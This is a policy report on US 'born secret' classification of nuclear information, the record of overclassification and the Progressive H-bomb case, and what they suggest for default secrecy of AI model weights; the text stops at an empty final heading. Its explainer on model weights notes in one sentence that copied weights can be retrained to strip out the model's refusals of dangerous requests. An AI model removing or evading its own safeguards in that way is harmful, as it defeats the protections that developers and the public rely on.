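# Born-secret classification, the costs of overclassification, and default secrecy for AI model weights

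## Two systems of official secrecy in the United States

The United States government keeps information secret under two legal systems. The larger one covers military plans, intelligence, diplomacy and most other matters of national security. Presidents run it by executive order, a directive to the executive branch that needs no vote in Congress. Information in this system is open until an authorised official makes it secret. The smaller system covers nuclear weapons and nuclear energy, and Congress created it in the Atomic Energy Act. Under the Act, nuclear information is secret from the moment somebody produces it until an official makes it open. Specialists call such information "born secret" or "born classified".

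Both systems grew out of an order President Franklin Roosevelt issued in March 1940, which placed the Army's and Navy's existing secrecy rules under presidential authority. The Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, kept its secrets under that order. The systems split in 1946, when Congress passed the first Atomic Energy Act. According to *History of Classification and Declassification* (1996), by the Energy Department's Office of Nuclear and National Security Information, Congress and the President wanted the stricter enforcement that comes with a statute, which binds every citizen. Congress replaced the Act in 1954 with the version still in force. Meanwhile, the ordinary system has changed as presidents have rewritten the order that governs it.

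### A document in the ordinary system

Suppose a Defense Department analyst writes a memo about a weakness in an air base's radio network. The memo starts out unclassified. It becomes secret only if an official with "original classification authority", the written power to declare information secret for the first time, decides that it should.

Under the current rules, set out in the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), an official may classify information only if the government owns or controls it, or if it was produced by or for the government. The information must also fall into one of eight subject categories, one of which includes the vulnerabilities of installations and systems. The official must determine that unauthorised disclosure "reasonably could be expected to result in damage to the national security", and must be able to identify or describe that damage. If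 there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy, the information must stay unclassified.

Few people hold this power, and the analyst is almost certainly not one of them. Nineteen agencies reported 1,661 delegations of it for fiscal year 2024, according to the *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) from the Information Security Oversight Office, the part of the National Archives that supervises the ordinary system. Even that system includes some default secrecy. An employee or contractor who lacks the authority but believes a new document needs secrecy must protect it as if it were classified and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide.

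If the official agrees with the analyst, the next choice is the level. There are three:

- Confidential, where disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause damage to national security
- Secret, where the expected damage is serious
- Top Secret, where it is exceptionally grave

An official who has significant doubt about which of two levels applies must choose the lower one. If the memo is classified Secret, the official marks it with a name and a reason, indicates which portions are secret, and sets a date or event at which the secrecy will end. An official who cannot settle on an earlier date uses ten years, or up to 25 if the subject is sensitive enough. Key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction and the identities of human intelligence sources can stay secret for longer. Otherwise, the memo becomes unclassified on the set date without another decision. A leak before then does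 not automatically declassify the memo, even if newspapers publish it widely.

The official's decision about the memo is original classification, the first judgement that a piece of information needs protection. Most secret documents are produced by derivative classification, as when a colleague repeats a paragraph of the memo in a briefing and marks the briefing Secret because the memo was Secret. This requires training but no original classification authority, and the colleague must respect the earlier decision and carry its markings forward. Agencies also gather their original decisions into classification guides, which list the elements of a subject that need protection and the level for each, and staff use these guides to mark new documents.

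In 2017 agencies made 58,501 original classification decisions and 49 million derivative ones, or more than 800 derivative decisions for every original one. Those are the last government-wide counts, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, a reform proposal from September 2026. The oversight office stopped publishing them because the agencies' data were poor and inconsistent, so the 49 million is a rough figure. Even so, the scale of derivative classification complicates the contrast between the two systems. People who mark documents from a guide rarely weigh the harm afresh, and for someone who does this all day the ordinary system may work much like default secrecy. The difference is that a particular official had to be able to describe the damage when making the original decision.

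A Secret clearance alone does not entitle someone to read the memo. A clearance is an agency's finding that a person is eligible to see classified information. The reader must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a "need to know", meaning that someone in the executive branch has determined that the reader requires this specific information for a lawful government task. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, Quist's specialist history of the subject, traces the need-to-know rule to civilian scientists, though it is usually associated with General Leslie Groves, the Army officer who ran the Manhattan Project and allowed people only the knowledge that their own jobs required. The leaders of a wartime research council adopted the rule before the Army took over the bomb project, to convince the military that academics could keep secrets. Quist also records that strict compartmentalization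 significantly delayed the Manhattan Project at least once.

### A document under the Atomic Energy Act

Suppose that an engineer at a nuclear weapons laboratory calculates how one component of a new warhead design will behave. The calculation is Restricted Data as soon as it exists. The Act uses this term for, in short, all data on nuclear weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium) and on the use of that material for energy. The Act itself classifies the calculation, so nobody with original classification authority needs to look at it or describe any damage. As Quist reads the Act, the government can remove information from the category but cannot add to it.

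The Energy Department's own regulations are a little softer. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), the department presumes that new information fitting the definition is Restricted Data until the director of its classification office makes an "initial determination". The director then weighs several things, among them whether knowledgeable people already know the information, whether it would help an adversary or a terrorist to build a weapon, and whether the public would benefit from publication. If significant doubt remains about the need for secrecy, the director cannot classify. (Quist, discussing an earlier version of this rule, doubted that the Act leaves officials so much discretion.)

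The two systems therefore resolve doubt in the same direction once an official reviews the engineer's calculation, but they differ in how they treat information before review. The analyst's memo was open while it awaited a decision, unless the analyst raised a concern, whereas the engineer's calculation is secret during that time, whether or not the engineer thinks it matters.

The calculation is then handled much like other classified information. It receives one of the same three levels, but the test for the lowest is slightly different. Nuclear information is Confidential if its release would pose an "undue risk to the common defense and security". The level and the category are separate labels. "Secret" is a level and indicates how grave the damage from a leak could be, while "Restricted Data" is a category and means that the Atomic Energy Act governs the document. Readers again must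 have a clearance and a need to know, although the nuclear clearances have their own names. After the 1954 Act, the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency then in charge, kept its "Q" clearance for full access and added an "L" clearance for people who needed only Confidential material.

This system also uses derivative classification. When a colleague builds the engineer's result into a longer report, a specially trained derivative classifier checks the report against a guide and marks it. The classifier can raise a marking but cannot declassify anything without specific authority from the department. The report carries no expiry date, because the Code of Federal Regulations forbids automatic declassification of Restricted Data. It therefore stays secret even if everyone forgets about it, whereas an ordinary secret eventually lapses without anyone acting.

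The systems also differ in whose information they cover, which matters a good deal for AI. The ordinary system covers only government information. The analyst's memo qualifies because the analyst works for the Defense Department, but an academic who worked out the same weakness without a government contract or government data would fall outside the order. Under the Atomic Energy Act, Restricted Data can originate with a private person or company that has never dealt with the government.

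### Model weights and the choice of a default

Model weights are the learned numbers that determine what an AI model can do. The model behind a chatbot turns text into numbers, uses its weights to perform a very long series of calculations on them, and turns the result back into text. Large models have many billions of weights. Engineers train a model on vast quantities of data, and a program adjusts the weights a little at a time until the outputs improve. Training a leading model takes enormous computing resources, but the finished weights are stored in computer files that are easy to copy. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's permission and without any controls the developer places on its own service. They can also train it further, for instance to remove its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Some developers keep the weights on their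 own machines and let customers send in questions over the internet, while others publish the weights for anyone to download.

*Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a June 2026 directive told US agencies to guard frontier models, and the data centres that power them, from foreign adversaries. Such protection differs from legal secrecy, because a company can secure its model weights against theft and still be free to publish them. A classify-by-default regime would remove that freedom by making every set of weights in some category secret from the end of training, or earlier, until an official released it. Private companies train most of the leading models, largely outside the reach of the ordinary classification system, which is one reason the Atomic Energy Act comes up in this discussion.

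A default determines how information is treated until someone reviews it, which matters because reviewers are few and slow. Default openness lets out harmful information that no one catches in time, while default secrecy withholds harmless information that no one has got round to releasing. Disclosure is usually permanent. Needless secrecy can in principle be reversed, but the people with the most reason to complain about it often do not know what they are missing.

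A little algebra makes the trade-off explicit. Let *p* be the share of unreviewed items that would do harm if they came out, *H* the average harm from releasing one of them, and *C* the average cost of keeping a harmless item secret. Per unreviewed item, default openness costs *pH* and default secrecy costs (1 − *p*)*C*. Secrecy is the cheaper default when

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*.

If the harm is ten thousand times the cost, secrecy is the better choice once roughly one item in ten thousand is dangerous. Quist finds similar reasoning behind the born-secret rule: a new discovery about atomic energy might matter so much to national security that control has to be immediate and absolute. The inequality is crude, however. *H* falls if a rival can make the same discovery without help, and *C* rises if other researchers needed the result. The number of unreviewed items isn't fixed either, because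 officials may feel little hurry to review items that are already secret by default.

Even within the ordinary system, presidents have disagreed about whether too much secrecy or too little is the worse error. According to the Office of Nuclear and National Security Information, President Carter ordered officials in 1978 to choose the less restrictive designation when in doubt, and President Reagan ordered them in 1982 to choose the more restrictive one. Under both orders, information became secret only after an official decided to classify it.

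This report examines what the nuclear rule and the record of overclassification show about default secrecy for model weights. Overclassification means making information secret when it does not meet the standard, or keeping it secret at too high a level or for too long. There is a great deal of evidence about it, mostly from the ordinary system rather than the born-secret one. The ordinary system was the main subject of the bipartisan Moynihan Commission, whose 1997 report is the best-known official study of government secrecy, and the oversight office inspects that same system.

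The findings on overclassification come from a system in which officials have to justify each first decision to keep something secret. Officials may well keep far too much more secret when no such decision is required, but that is an inference. The nuclear category is much narrower than "national security", the people who apply it have training in the subject, and the Energy Department must review its classification guides at least every five years. Any of these could limit needless secrecy. An argument about AI that relies on the overclassification findings has to show that they also apply when information is secret by default.

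## How information becomes Restricted Data when it is created

The born-secret rule grew out of wartime practice. In 1940 physicists in the United States began to withhold papers on nuclear fission, partly because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. The government had not asked them to. Quist records that by June a committee under the physicist Gregory Breit was reviewing fission papers before publication. The Army took over the bomb project in 1942 and made secrecy compulsory.

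Richard Hewlett, the Energy Department's chief historian, wrote a study of the "born-classified" concept for a congressional inquiry, which appears as the appendix to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980). Hewlett wrote that everything in the Manhattan Project was born classified, including the project's existence. After the bombing of Hiroshima, the government published a general description of the science but kept every technical specification secret, even the basic physical properties of the heavy elements.

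Peacetime secrecy on this scale needed a law, and the first serious draft, Senator Brien McMahon's bill of December 1945, was fairly liberal. It would have let "basic scientific information", such as theoretical physics, circulate freely. A new Atomic Energy Commission could have restricted "related technical information", meaning techniques for applying the science, but only within the terms of the Espionage Act, the general law against spying.

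McMahon's committee dropped this scheme during almost four months of hearings and closed meetings. News of Soviet spying on atomic projects in the United States and Canada broke in January and February 1946. Secretary of War Robert Patterson told the senators that the Espionage Act had gaps, including that it did not stop people from passing on militarily valuable information that private individuals had discovered for themselves. The committee gave up the distinction between science and technique, which Hewlett calls unworkable. It renamed the section from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information" and created a new category, Restricted Data.

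The 1946 definition covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, on producing fissionable material, and on using that material to generate power. It excluded any data the Commission found could be published "without adversely affecting the common defense and security". Hewlett traces the born-classified concept to these words. Everything about the technology was already secret in 1946, and the definition kept it secret until the Commission decided otherwise. The Commission adopted the concept as a working assumption, although its staff almost never used the phrase "born classified".

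The senators did not expect the secrets to last. Their report said that "the book of nature is open to careful, painstaking readers the world over", and that secrecy would give less protection each day. House members were more anxious. Some called even the tightened bill a liberal plot to give the bomb to the Soviet Union, and an attempt to send the bill back to committee failed by only nine votes.

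### The 1954 Act and the present definition

By 1954 the American monopoly on the bomb was gone and companies wanted to build power reactors. President Eisenhower asked Congress to loosen the law, and Congress wrote a new Atomic Energy Act. Private firms could now see some Restricted Data if they accepted the Commission's security rules. The definition hardly changed. It covers all data on three subjects:

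- the "design, manufacture, or utilization of atomic weapons" (Congress added "design" in 1954)
- the production of special nuclear material, which was the new name for fissionable material
- the use of that material to produce energy, which brings in reactors

Data on these subjects is Restricted Data unless the government has declassified it or removed it from the category. Under the U.S. Code's *Classification and declassification of Restricted Data*, the test for declassification is whether publication would pose "undue risk to the common defense and security".

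Only the subject of information determines whether it is Restricted Data, so a minor reactor measurement enters the category in the same way as a warhead blueprint. But the government can remove whole subjects from the category as well as single documents. K. E. Fields, general manager of the Atomic Energy Commission, told Congress in 1956 that new findings in an area were open from the start once the Commission had removed that area. The extent of born secrecy therefore depends on how much the government has already released.

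Congress came close to abandoning the rule in 1954. An early draft of the bill would have ended the secrecy of each item after three years unless officials specifically found that it should continue. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which handled the bill, replaced that provision with a more radical one. It would have given the Commission the power to classify as well as declassify, so that nothing would have become Restricted Data without a decision.

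Then J. Lee Rankin, an Assistant Attorney General, objected that prosecutors in an espionage trial would have to prove that the Commission had classified the information properly, and might have to put secret classification guides into evidence. The committee went back to secrecy by definition. In a 1980 article that the House Committee on Government Operations reprinted, law professor Mary Cheh noted that the drafters forgot to correct the section's heading. It still reads "Classification and declassification of Restricted Data", although Cheh found no power to classify anything in the section as it then stood. So the rule survived 1954 at least partly because it made spies easier to convict.

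### Offences and injunctions

Creating Restricted Data is not a crime. Energy Department witnesses told the House committee in 1980 that the Act did not prohibit mere possession either. The offences concern what people do with the data, and nearly all of them require a particular state of mind. The table lists the offences as they stood in 1980.

| Conduct | Who can commit it | State of mind | Maximum penalty |
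|---|---|---|---|
| Communicating Restricted Data | Anyone | Intent to harm the United States or to give a foreign nation an advantage | Life in prison |
| Communicating Restricted Data | Anyone | Reason to believe that someone will use the data to harm the United States or to give a foreign nation an advantage | Ten years in prison and a $10,000 fine |
| Receiving Restricted Data | Anyone | Intent to harm the United States or to give a foreign nation an advantage | Life in prison |
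| Tampering with Restricted Data | Anyone | Intent to harm the United States or to give a foreign nation an advantage | Life in prison |
| Disclosing Restricted Data to an unauthorised person | Present and former officials, contractors and licensees | Knowledge, or reason to believe, that the data is Restricted Data | A $2,500 fine |
| Breaking the security regulations | People subject to the regulations | Wilfulness | Two years in prison and a $5,000 fine |

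In 1954 the maximum for the offences that require intent had been death, if the jury recommended it.

The words "reason to believe" matter most to scientists and publishers, since few of them intend any harm. No court had interpreted the phrase in the Atomic Energy Act when Cheh wrote. But in *Gorin v. United States* (1941) the Supreme Court had read nearly identical words in the Espionage Act broadly, holding that helping a foreign nation was enough even if the United States suffered no injury. On that reading, a physicist who publishes a discovery to benefit American science could be guilty simply for knowing that it would also help foreign physicists.

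Paul McCloskey, a California congressman and former prosecutor, thought convictions were much less likely than this suggests. The government would have to persuade twelve jurors beyond a reasonable doubt that a private citizen had the required intent or reason to believe. He complained that officials relied on the threat of a prosecution they would probably lose.

If the responsible agency judges that someone is about to violate the Act, the Attorney General can also ask a court for an injunction, an order forbidding the violation. The Commission made this judgment until the 1970s, when Congress abolished the Commission and the Energy Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission inherited its duties. An injunction against publication is a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it appears, and US courts presume such bans unconstitutional. The government did win an injunction against *The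 Progressive* magazine in 1979. Cheh found no evidence that Congress realised in 1946 or 1954 that the government might use this power against the press.

### What scientists could safely publish

If a law makes whole subjects secret and officials release them piece by piece, people need to know which pieces have been declassified, and in the 1950s many did not. Theodore Kenyon, a patent lawyer, told the Joint Committee in 1957 that nobody outside the Commission's declassification division knew for certain what was open. He said outsiders dared not publish "an original thought or indeed anything except what they know to be stale".

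In 1954 Jerome Luntz, the editor of *Nucleonics* magazine, pointed out that people without a clearance could not be told what was secret. He asked what would happen if the magazine requested an article on making reactor fuel from the Commission, learned that the area was classified, and then printed an unsolicited article on the same subject from abroad. Representative Durham, a member of the committee, had a similar worry about a physicist who had never dealt with the Commission or seen a classified document, but who wrote something for a newspaper that turned out to be restricted. The problem remained in 1979, when the only available list of information removed from the category was more than six years old and the Energy Department admitted to Cheh that it was obsolete.

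Other critics thought the rule was holding back the science itself. V. Lawrence Parsegian, a professor of nuclear engineering at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, argued that only a "favored few" could come up with new ideas about reactors, because no one else could learn what the current problems were. He believed this was one reason classified reactor work had yielded so few patentable inventions.

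Most of these witnesses came from the universities and industries that stood to gain from openness, and they mostly gave impressions rather than measurements. The Commission denied that its classification rules had hindered peaceful development, but its own director of classification, J. G. Beckerly, had conceded in 1953 that it was pointless to withhold reactor data comparable to what other countries had published.

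The critics mostly accepted the rule for weapons. Oscar Ruebhausen of the New York City bar wanted atomic data to be "born free", with exceptions for categories such as weapons manufacture. An official panel on peaceful uses of atomic energy, chaired by Robert McKinney, recommended in 1956 that Congress consider limiting the born-classified concept to the design, manufacture and use of weapons. Parsegian also wanted to keep weapons design and testing secret. The critics objected to extending the rule to reactors, which had a large civilian use and which other countries were also developing.

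### Whether the rule covers private work

Although the government has long maintained that the Act covers private work, Hewlett's study shows how uncertain officials were about this behind closed doors.

The question first came up in 1947, when Attorney General Tom Clark advised the Commission that there was "considerable indication" that Congress had meant to cover all atomic development, whoever sponsored it. He admitted difficulties and suggested that Congress could remove the doubt by adding words such as "whatever the source or origin". The Commission passed the letter to the Joint Committee, which did nothing. Through the 1950s the Commission avoided the issue. Companies that worked with Restricted Data did so under contracts or access agreements that bound them to secrecy whatever the Act meant.

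That arrangement came under strain in 1960, when several American companies took an interest in the gas centrifuge, a machine that spins uranium gas to separate the isotope needed for bombs. Centrifuge plants might be small, cheap and easy to hide. But private companies in Western Europe had done much of the recent research, and an American firm might be able to proceed without the Commission's data. In 1961 the Commission applied its access rules to centrifuge work "irrespective of whether" a company wanted that data. The new wording implied that private research could itself produce Restricted Data, though the Commission did not say so openly.

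In 1964 the Commission's staff finally stated that the definition of Restricted Data covered information produced by any person, even one who had never taken part in a government atomic programme. They did so in a paper accompanying a draft regulation, Part 26, which would have required a permit to pass on what they came to call "Private Restricted Data". Wayne Barrett, a Justice Department lawyer, was unpersuaded. He argued that controlling private ideas would have been a drastic step, and that one would expect Congress to have mentioned it. Franklin Parks, the Commission's lawyer on the subject, saw "substantial merit" in Barrett's points but replied that Barrett had ignored the overriding concern in 1945 and 1946 to protect the secret of the bomb.

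The Justice Department eventually agreed to a version without explicit criminal penalties, and the Commission published it for comment in 1967. The New York City Bar Association's atomic energy committee replied that the definition was "fragile support" for such a limit on private rights, and that the regulation would violate the constitutional protection of free speech. The staff rewrote the regulation. In January 1969 the commissioners, still not convinced, sent the legal questions to outside lawyers, and the Commission never issued Part 26.

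The government did not have to settle the question, because it went back to "no-fund contracts", under which a company received no money but accepted the secrecy rules. Cheh describes four companies that did their own centrifuge research in the 1960s, first with access permits and later under such a contract. One of them had no other business. In 1967 the government decided that stopping private work on the process would best serve national security.

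The text of the Act supports both sides. The broad reading, which includes private work, rests on the words "all data" and the absence of any exception for private sources. The patent sections are also written on the assumption that a private application can contain Restricted Data, and another section covers data on other countries' atomic programmes, which the US government did not produce. The most direct support comes from a 1948 book by James Newman and Byron Miller, who had worked for McMahon's committee. They wrote that it made no difference whether the data came from a government laboratory or from an individual scientist's private research.

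The narrow reading limits Restricted Data to information that the government owns or controls. Its supporters can point to the many provisions about giving people "access" to Restricted Data after a security investigation, which make little sense for a scientist who worked out the data alone. The 1954 Act also denies the Commission any power to restrict information beyond what the law grants, in a clause that the Commission had asked Congress to leave out.

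The legislative record contains very little on this point. In 1954 E. Blythe Stason, dean of the University of Michigan Law School, asked the Joint Committee in writing whether the definition covered data that private operators had developed but not yet reported. Stason added that if operators were to proceed at their own risk, the Act should make that clear. The committee did not respond. Cheh concluded that the Act was too ambiguous to justify constitutionally doubtful controls. Cheh also thought that even if the Act did cover private data, only the espionage-type offences applied, and the government could not require clearances from people with no ties to it.

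Congress most likely chose words broad enough to cover private work without deciding whether it wanted to cover it. Some of the committee's staff evidently thought the drafters meant to bind private people, and Patterson had told the senators about the gap in the Espionage Act. But there is no sign that Congress as a whole considered the matter. As the New York lawyers pointed out, important private research began only after the 1954 Act.

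In June 1980 the Energy Department told the House Committee on Government Operations that the born-classified concept was as vital in an age of nuclear proliferation and terrorism as it had been after the Second World War, and opposed any major overhaul of the Act's enforcement provisions. The committee published the history but took no position because it was still waiting for newly released documents from the *Progressive* case. McCloskey, writing separately, proposed a bill that would have excluded lawfully published data, and anything derived from it, from the definition of Restricted Data. The bill would also have required proof of a specific intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation before a court could punish a private citizen.

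### John Aristotle Phillips's bomb design

In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public information. He wanted to show that the government needed stronger safeguards on plutonium, because if a below-average physics student could design a bomb, almost any intelligent person could.

On the broad reading, Phillips's paper was Restricted Data from the moment he wrote it, because it concerned the design of an atomic weapon. His use of public sources would have mattered only if the government had declassified the information in them, and the government has since argued in court that a new combination of public facts can be secret even if some of the facts are not. Phillips could lawfully have kept the paper to himself. Giving it to a professor would have counted as communication, but it would have been a crime only if he intended harm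 or had reason to believe harm would follow, and submitting coursework is poor evidence of either. If he had planned to publish the paper, a court might have issued an injunction. On the narrow reading, none of this applies, because Phillips used no government secrets.

The government's response is less clear, and its classification of Phillips's paper should be treated as unconfirmed. Zhang and Henderson write in *AI “Born Secret”?* that the government classified the paper and made distribution illegal under the Act, but they cite no document for this. McCloskey's 1980 account of people whose writings the Energy Department had classified included three private citizens, none of them Phillips. That is weak evidence against the claim, because McCloskey did not claim to be complete and the department did not yet exist in 1976.

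There is better evidence for a similar case from two years later. In May 1978, according to McCloskey, a Harvard student named Dmitri Rotow found a document called "Final Design Status of the TX-7" in the public library at Los Alamos and wrote a paper on its contents. The Energy Department classified the paper.

### Private inventions under the Invention Secrecy Act

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 also covers private ideas, but it leaves an invention in any field open until an official orders otherwise. Only an inventor who applies for a patent can receive a secrecy order. The Patent Office can show the application to the defence agencies, and if the head of an agency believes that disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security", the office must issue an order and withhold the patent. The order lasts a year unless the agency renews it, and the inventor can claim compensation.

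Cheh noted that the Invention Secrecy Act was the only statute that explicitly let the government impose secrecy on privately developed information. This supports the narrow reading of the Atomic Energy Act, since it shows that Congress could refer explicitly to private ideas when it meant to control them.

The system was not lenient, even though its default was openness. By 1980 no court had ever reviewed whether a secrecy order was appropriate. Agencies did not have to reconsider their orders during the national emergency that President Truman proclaimed in December 1950, which for this purpose lasted until March 1979. The number of orders in force stayed between 4,100 and 5,100 for the two decades after 1958. The House Committee on Government Operations called inventors' right to compensation "more illusory than real". Inventors had filed 29 claims with the Defense Department since 1945,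 about one for every thousand orders that the military's patent board had requested.

Nuclear inventions fall under both laws. Anyone who invents something useful for producing special nuclear material or atomic energy must either apply for a patent or report the invention to the Energy Department, and the department finds out either way. In 1980 it was sponsoring secrecy orders on 76 privately owned patent applications. Such orders had lasted 11 years on average.

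In July 1970, Keith Brueckner, a physicist at KMS Fusion, applied for a patent on fuel pellets for controlled nuclear fusion. Officials treated the application as Restricted Data and had placed it under a secrecy order by October. They declassified it in 1974 and lifted the order, but the Patent Office then refused the patent under the Atomic Energy Act, which bars patents on inventions useful solely in atomic weapons. Brueckner appealed, with the Energy Department's support. In June 1980, a court ruled that the bar did not apply because the pellets had uses other than weapons.

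## The Progressive case and the limits of enforcement

Journalists, unlike patent applicants, don't have to show their work to the government. In 1979 the Energy Department tried to stop the magazine The Progressive from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The department knew about the article only because someone had given it a draft and the editors had then sent it a copy.

*The Progressive* was a left-leaning monthly magazine from Madison, Wisconsin, with a circulation of about 40,000. In 1978 its editors asked Howard Morland, a freelance writer, to look into government secrecy about nuclear weapons. Morland set out to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. He thought officials kept the public out of debates on weapons policy by claiming that the bomb depended on a great secret, and that he could disprove this claim by showing that anyone could find out how it worked.

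Morland had taken only a few undergraduate science courses. He spent six months reading, visiting weapons plants and museums, and interviewing Energy Department officials, according to *Born Secret* (DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues, 1981). The government never argued that he had seen classified documents.

*Born Secret* is the work of four physicists, Alexander DeVolpi, Gerald Marsh, Theodore Postol and George Stanford, who worked at Argonne National Laboratory under an Energy Department contract. All four later gave evidence supporting the magazine, so they were not neutral. They had reviewed Morland's draft before the lawsuit, and their reaction was mixed. A couple of his ideas were new to them, though none had tried to work out how to build a hydrogen bomb. They found serious errors and no quantities, and thought a country starting from the article would still need a multibillion-dollar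 programme. Most of them saw no harm in publishing it, but Stanford worried that it would remove some of the bomb's mystique and prompt research that nobody would otherwise have begun.

Another reviewer gave his copy to George Rathjens, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Rathjens urged the magazine to drop the article, and when it refused, he sent the draft to the Energy Department. On February 27, 1979, the managing editor, Samuel Day, sent the department the final version and asked it to check the technical accuracy. The trial judge, Robert Warren, found in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979) that officials had decided a significant part of the article was Restricted Data. They offered to help rewrite those passages. The magazine replied that it would publish everything unless a court stopped it, and the government sued the next day.

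### The presumption against prior restraint

American courts have long treated a prior restraint, which keeps the public from ever reading something, as worse than a prosecution after publication. They presume against prior restraints but make an exception for national security, and the limits of that exception are vague.

The exception comes from *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), in which the Supreme Court struck down an injunction against a newspaper accused of defamation. Chief Justice Hughes added that in wartime a government might stop a paper from printing "the sailing dates of transports or the number and location of troops". The case had nothing to do with war, so this was an aside, but later courts treated it as the main authority for restraining the press on security grounds.

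In 1971 the Nixon administration tried to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American decisions on Vietnam. The Supreme Court ruled against the government six to three. Its unsigned opinion held only that the government had not met its "heavy burden", and the justices gave their reasons separately.

The House Committee on Government Operations set out how far apart the justices were in the Pentagon Papers case. Justice Brennan would have required proof that publication "must inevitably, directly, and immediately" cause a disaster, and mentioned nuclear holocaust as a possible example. Justice Stewart's test was "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people". Justice White was confident that publishing the papers would do substantial damage, but voted for the newspapers because Congress had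 not expressly authorised an injunction. Justice Marshall also stressed the lack of a statute. Justice Harlan, dissenting, thought judges should barely second-guess the executive.

White's opinion left room for an injunction authorized by statute. The Atomic Energy Act provides for injunctions, so in 1979 the government could point to the kind of statute it had lacked in 1971. The magazine's lawyers answered that White had wanted "express" and "appropriately limited" authority, and that the Act did not mention publication.

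### Warren's injunction

Warren, a federal judge in Milwaukee, issued a temporary restraining order on March 9, and on March 26 he heard the request for a longer ban. He based his decision on affidavits. Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate in physics, stated in an affidavit for the government that the article's design concepts did not appear in the public literature. The magazine also had experts, including a physicist who had once overseen thermonuclear weapons design at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory. Warren considered appointing a panel of experts to advise him but concluded that this would only produce more opinions.

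The magazine's lawyers accepted security clearances to read the secret filings. Morland and the editors declined them because a clearance would have bound them to silence. They therefore missed the closed hearings, and their lawyers could not tell them what happened there.

Warren first proposed mediation by two weapons scientists, two media representatives and a lawyer or retired judge. The magazine refused. Its lawyer told the court that the editors did not consider their First Amendment rights negotiable, according to *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb* (1979), a report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press. Warren then issued a preliminary injunction, meant to last until a full trial. As far as he knew, no American court had ever restrained a publication in this way.

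Warren gave three reasons why the Pentagon Papers decision did not protect the magazine:

- The Pentagon Papers were history, between three and twenty years old.
- The government had shown little in 1971 beyond possible embarrassment.
- A specific statute applied this time, which he called the most vital difference.

The second reason is hard to reconcile with White's opinion, because he expected the Pentagon Papers to do real damage and still ruled for the newspapers. The first and third are stronger. Weapons information stays sensitive longer than diplomatic history, and the Act provided for injunctions, although Congress had never discussed using them against the press.

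Warren compared the article to the troop movements in *Near*, reasoning that machines and bombs had largely replaced foot soldiers. The comparison works for the scale of the harm but not for its timing. An enemy that learns a sailing date can sink the ship that week. By Warren's own account, the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, and a country would still need a large industry and many gifted scientists to build a bomb. He thought the article could help a medium-sized nation to "move faster", but a foreign government would have to decide to build one and then work on it for years before anyone came to harm. Warren nevertheless found that the damage would be "direct, immediate and irreparable", which is a very loose use of "immediate".

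Warren's better argument was what he called the "disparity of risk". If he wrongly ruled against the magazine, he would infringe its rights, but someone could later correct the mistake. A wrong ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". The inequality in the first section follows the same reasoning, but it requires a probability, which Warren did not estimate. When the possible harm is annihilation, almost any probability is enough to justify restraint, so the presumption against prior restraint has no effect. Brennan's demand for proof of inevitable harm would have ruled out this kind of calculation.

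Warren also saw no plausible reason why the public needed technical details to debate nuclear policy. DeVolpi and colleagues partly disagreed. They thought citizens needed some of the concepts to judge official claims about a nuclear test ban, but conceded that many of Morland's details did little for his case against secrecy.

### Whether public facts can add up to a secret

The government argued first that the article contained a core of information that nobody had published before. If that was true, the case needed no new theory of secrecy. The government's second argument was that public information could become secret when "drawn together, synthesized and collated" in a way that threatened grave harm. Warren accepted the first argument as fact, and his reasoning supported the second.

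The argument from compilation rests on the skill needed to compile the facts. Warren pointed out that Morland had to tell relevant facts from irrelevant ones, ask the right questions and make good guesses. A reader of the finished article could skip that work. Warren recalled that the physicist G. I. Taylor had worked out the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine, which most readers could not have done. He also cited French physicists in the late 1930s who overlooked an elementary point about chain reactions, and nobody else noticed for about a year.

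The defence replied that people cannot violate a secrecy law by collecting what anyone may lawfully read. It relied on *United States v. Heine* (1945), an espionage case in which Heine had compiled reports on the American aircraft industry for Germany. His sources included magazines, technical catalogues, letters to manufacturers and exhibits at the New York World's Fair. The appeals court noted that all of this material was available to anyone willing "to find, sift and collate it". Morland was writing for American readers, not a hostile power.

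Other courts had been less willing to treat information as public. In *Alfred A. Knopf, Inc. v. Colby* (1975), an appeals court held that a leak does not put classified information in the public domain, because readers cannot tell whether an unofficial report is true. In a 1978 case about files on the assassination of Martin Luther King, a judge held that an expert's ability to work out deleted names did not make those names public. Together, the decisions suggest that official publication usually ends secrecy, and that public knowledge of the parts does not necessarily amount to knowledge of the whole. But the last two cases concerned government records, and neither showed that the government could suppress a private person's own synthesis.

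A good synthesis can indeed be worth more than its sources, but the argument is weaker on who would benefit. A country able to build a hydrogen bomb has physicists far better qualified than Morland, and they could do what he did in six months. Only five countries had the weapon some 26 years after the first American one, which Warren took as evidence against the claim that the information was easy to get. DeVolpi and colleagues explained this differently, saying that ordinary atomic bombs already gave most small countries more destructive power than they could use. The French example does suggest that competent specialists can miss a simple idea, so the article might have saved somebody time, though nobody in the case showed how much.

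The born-secret rule also raises a problem of fair warning, because a writer who uses only open sources has no obvious way to know when the collection has become secret. Under ordinary classification, a court can at least examine an official's decision, but under the born-secret rule it may have only the subject matter to go on. The magazine argued that this made the Act unconstitutionally vague. Warren disagreed, at least as the Act applied to this article. The objection was fairly weak here because officials had told the editors on March 1 that the article contained Restricted Data. It would be much stronger for a writer who had received no warning.

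### The appeal and the Hansen letter

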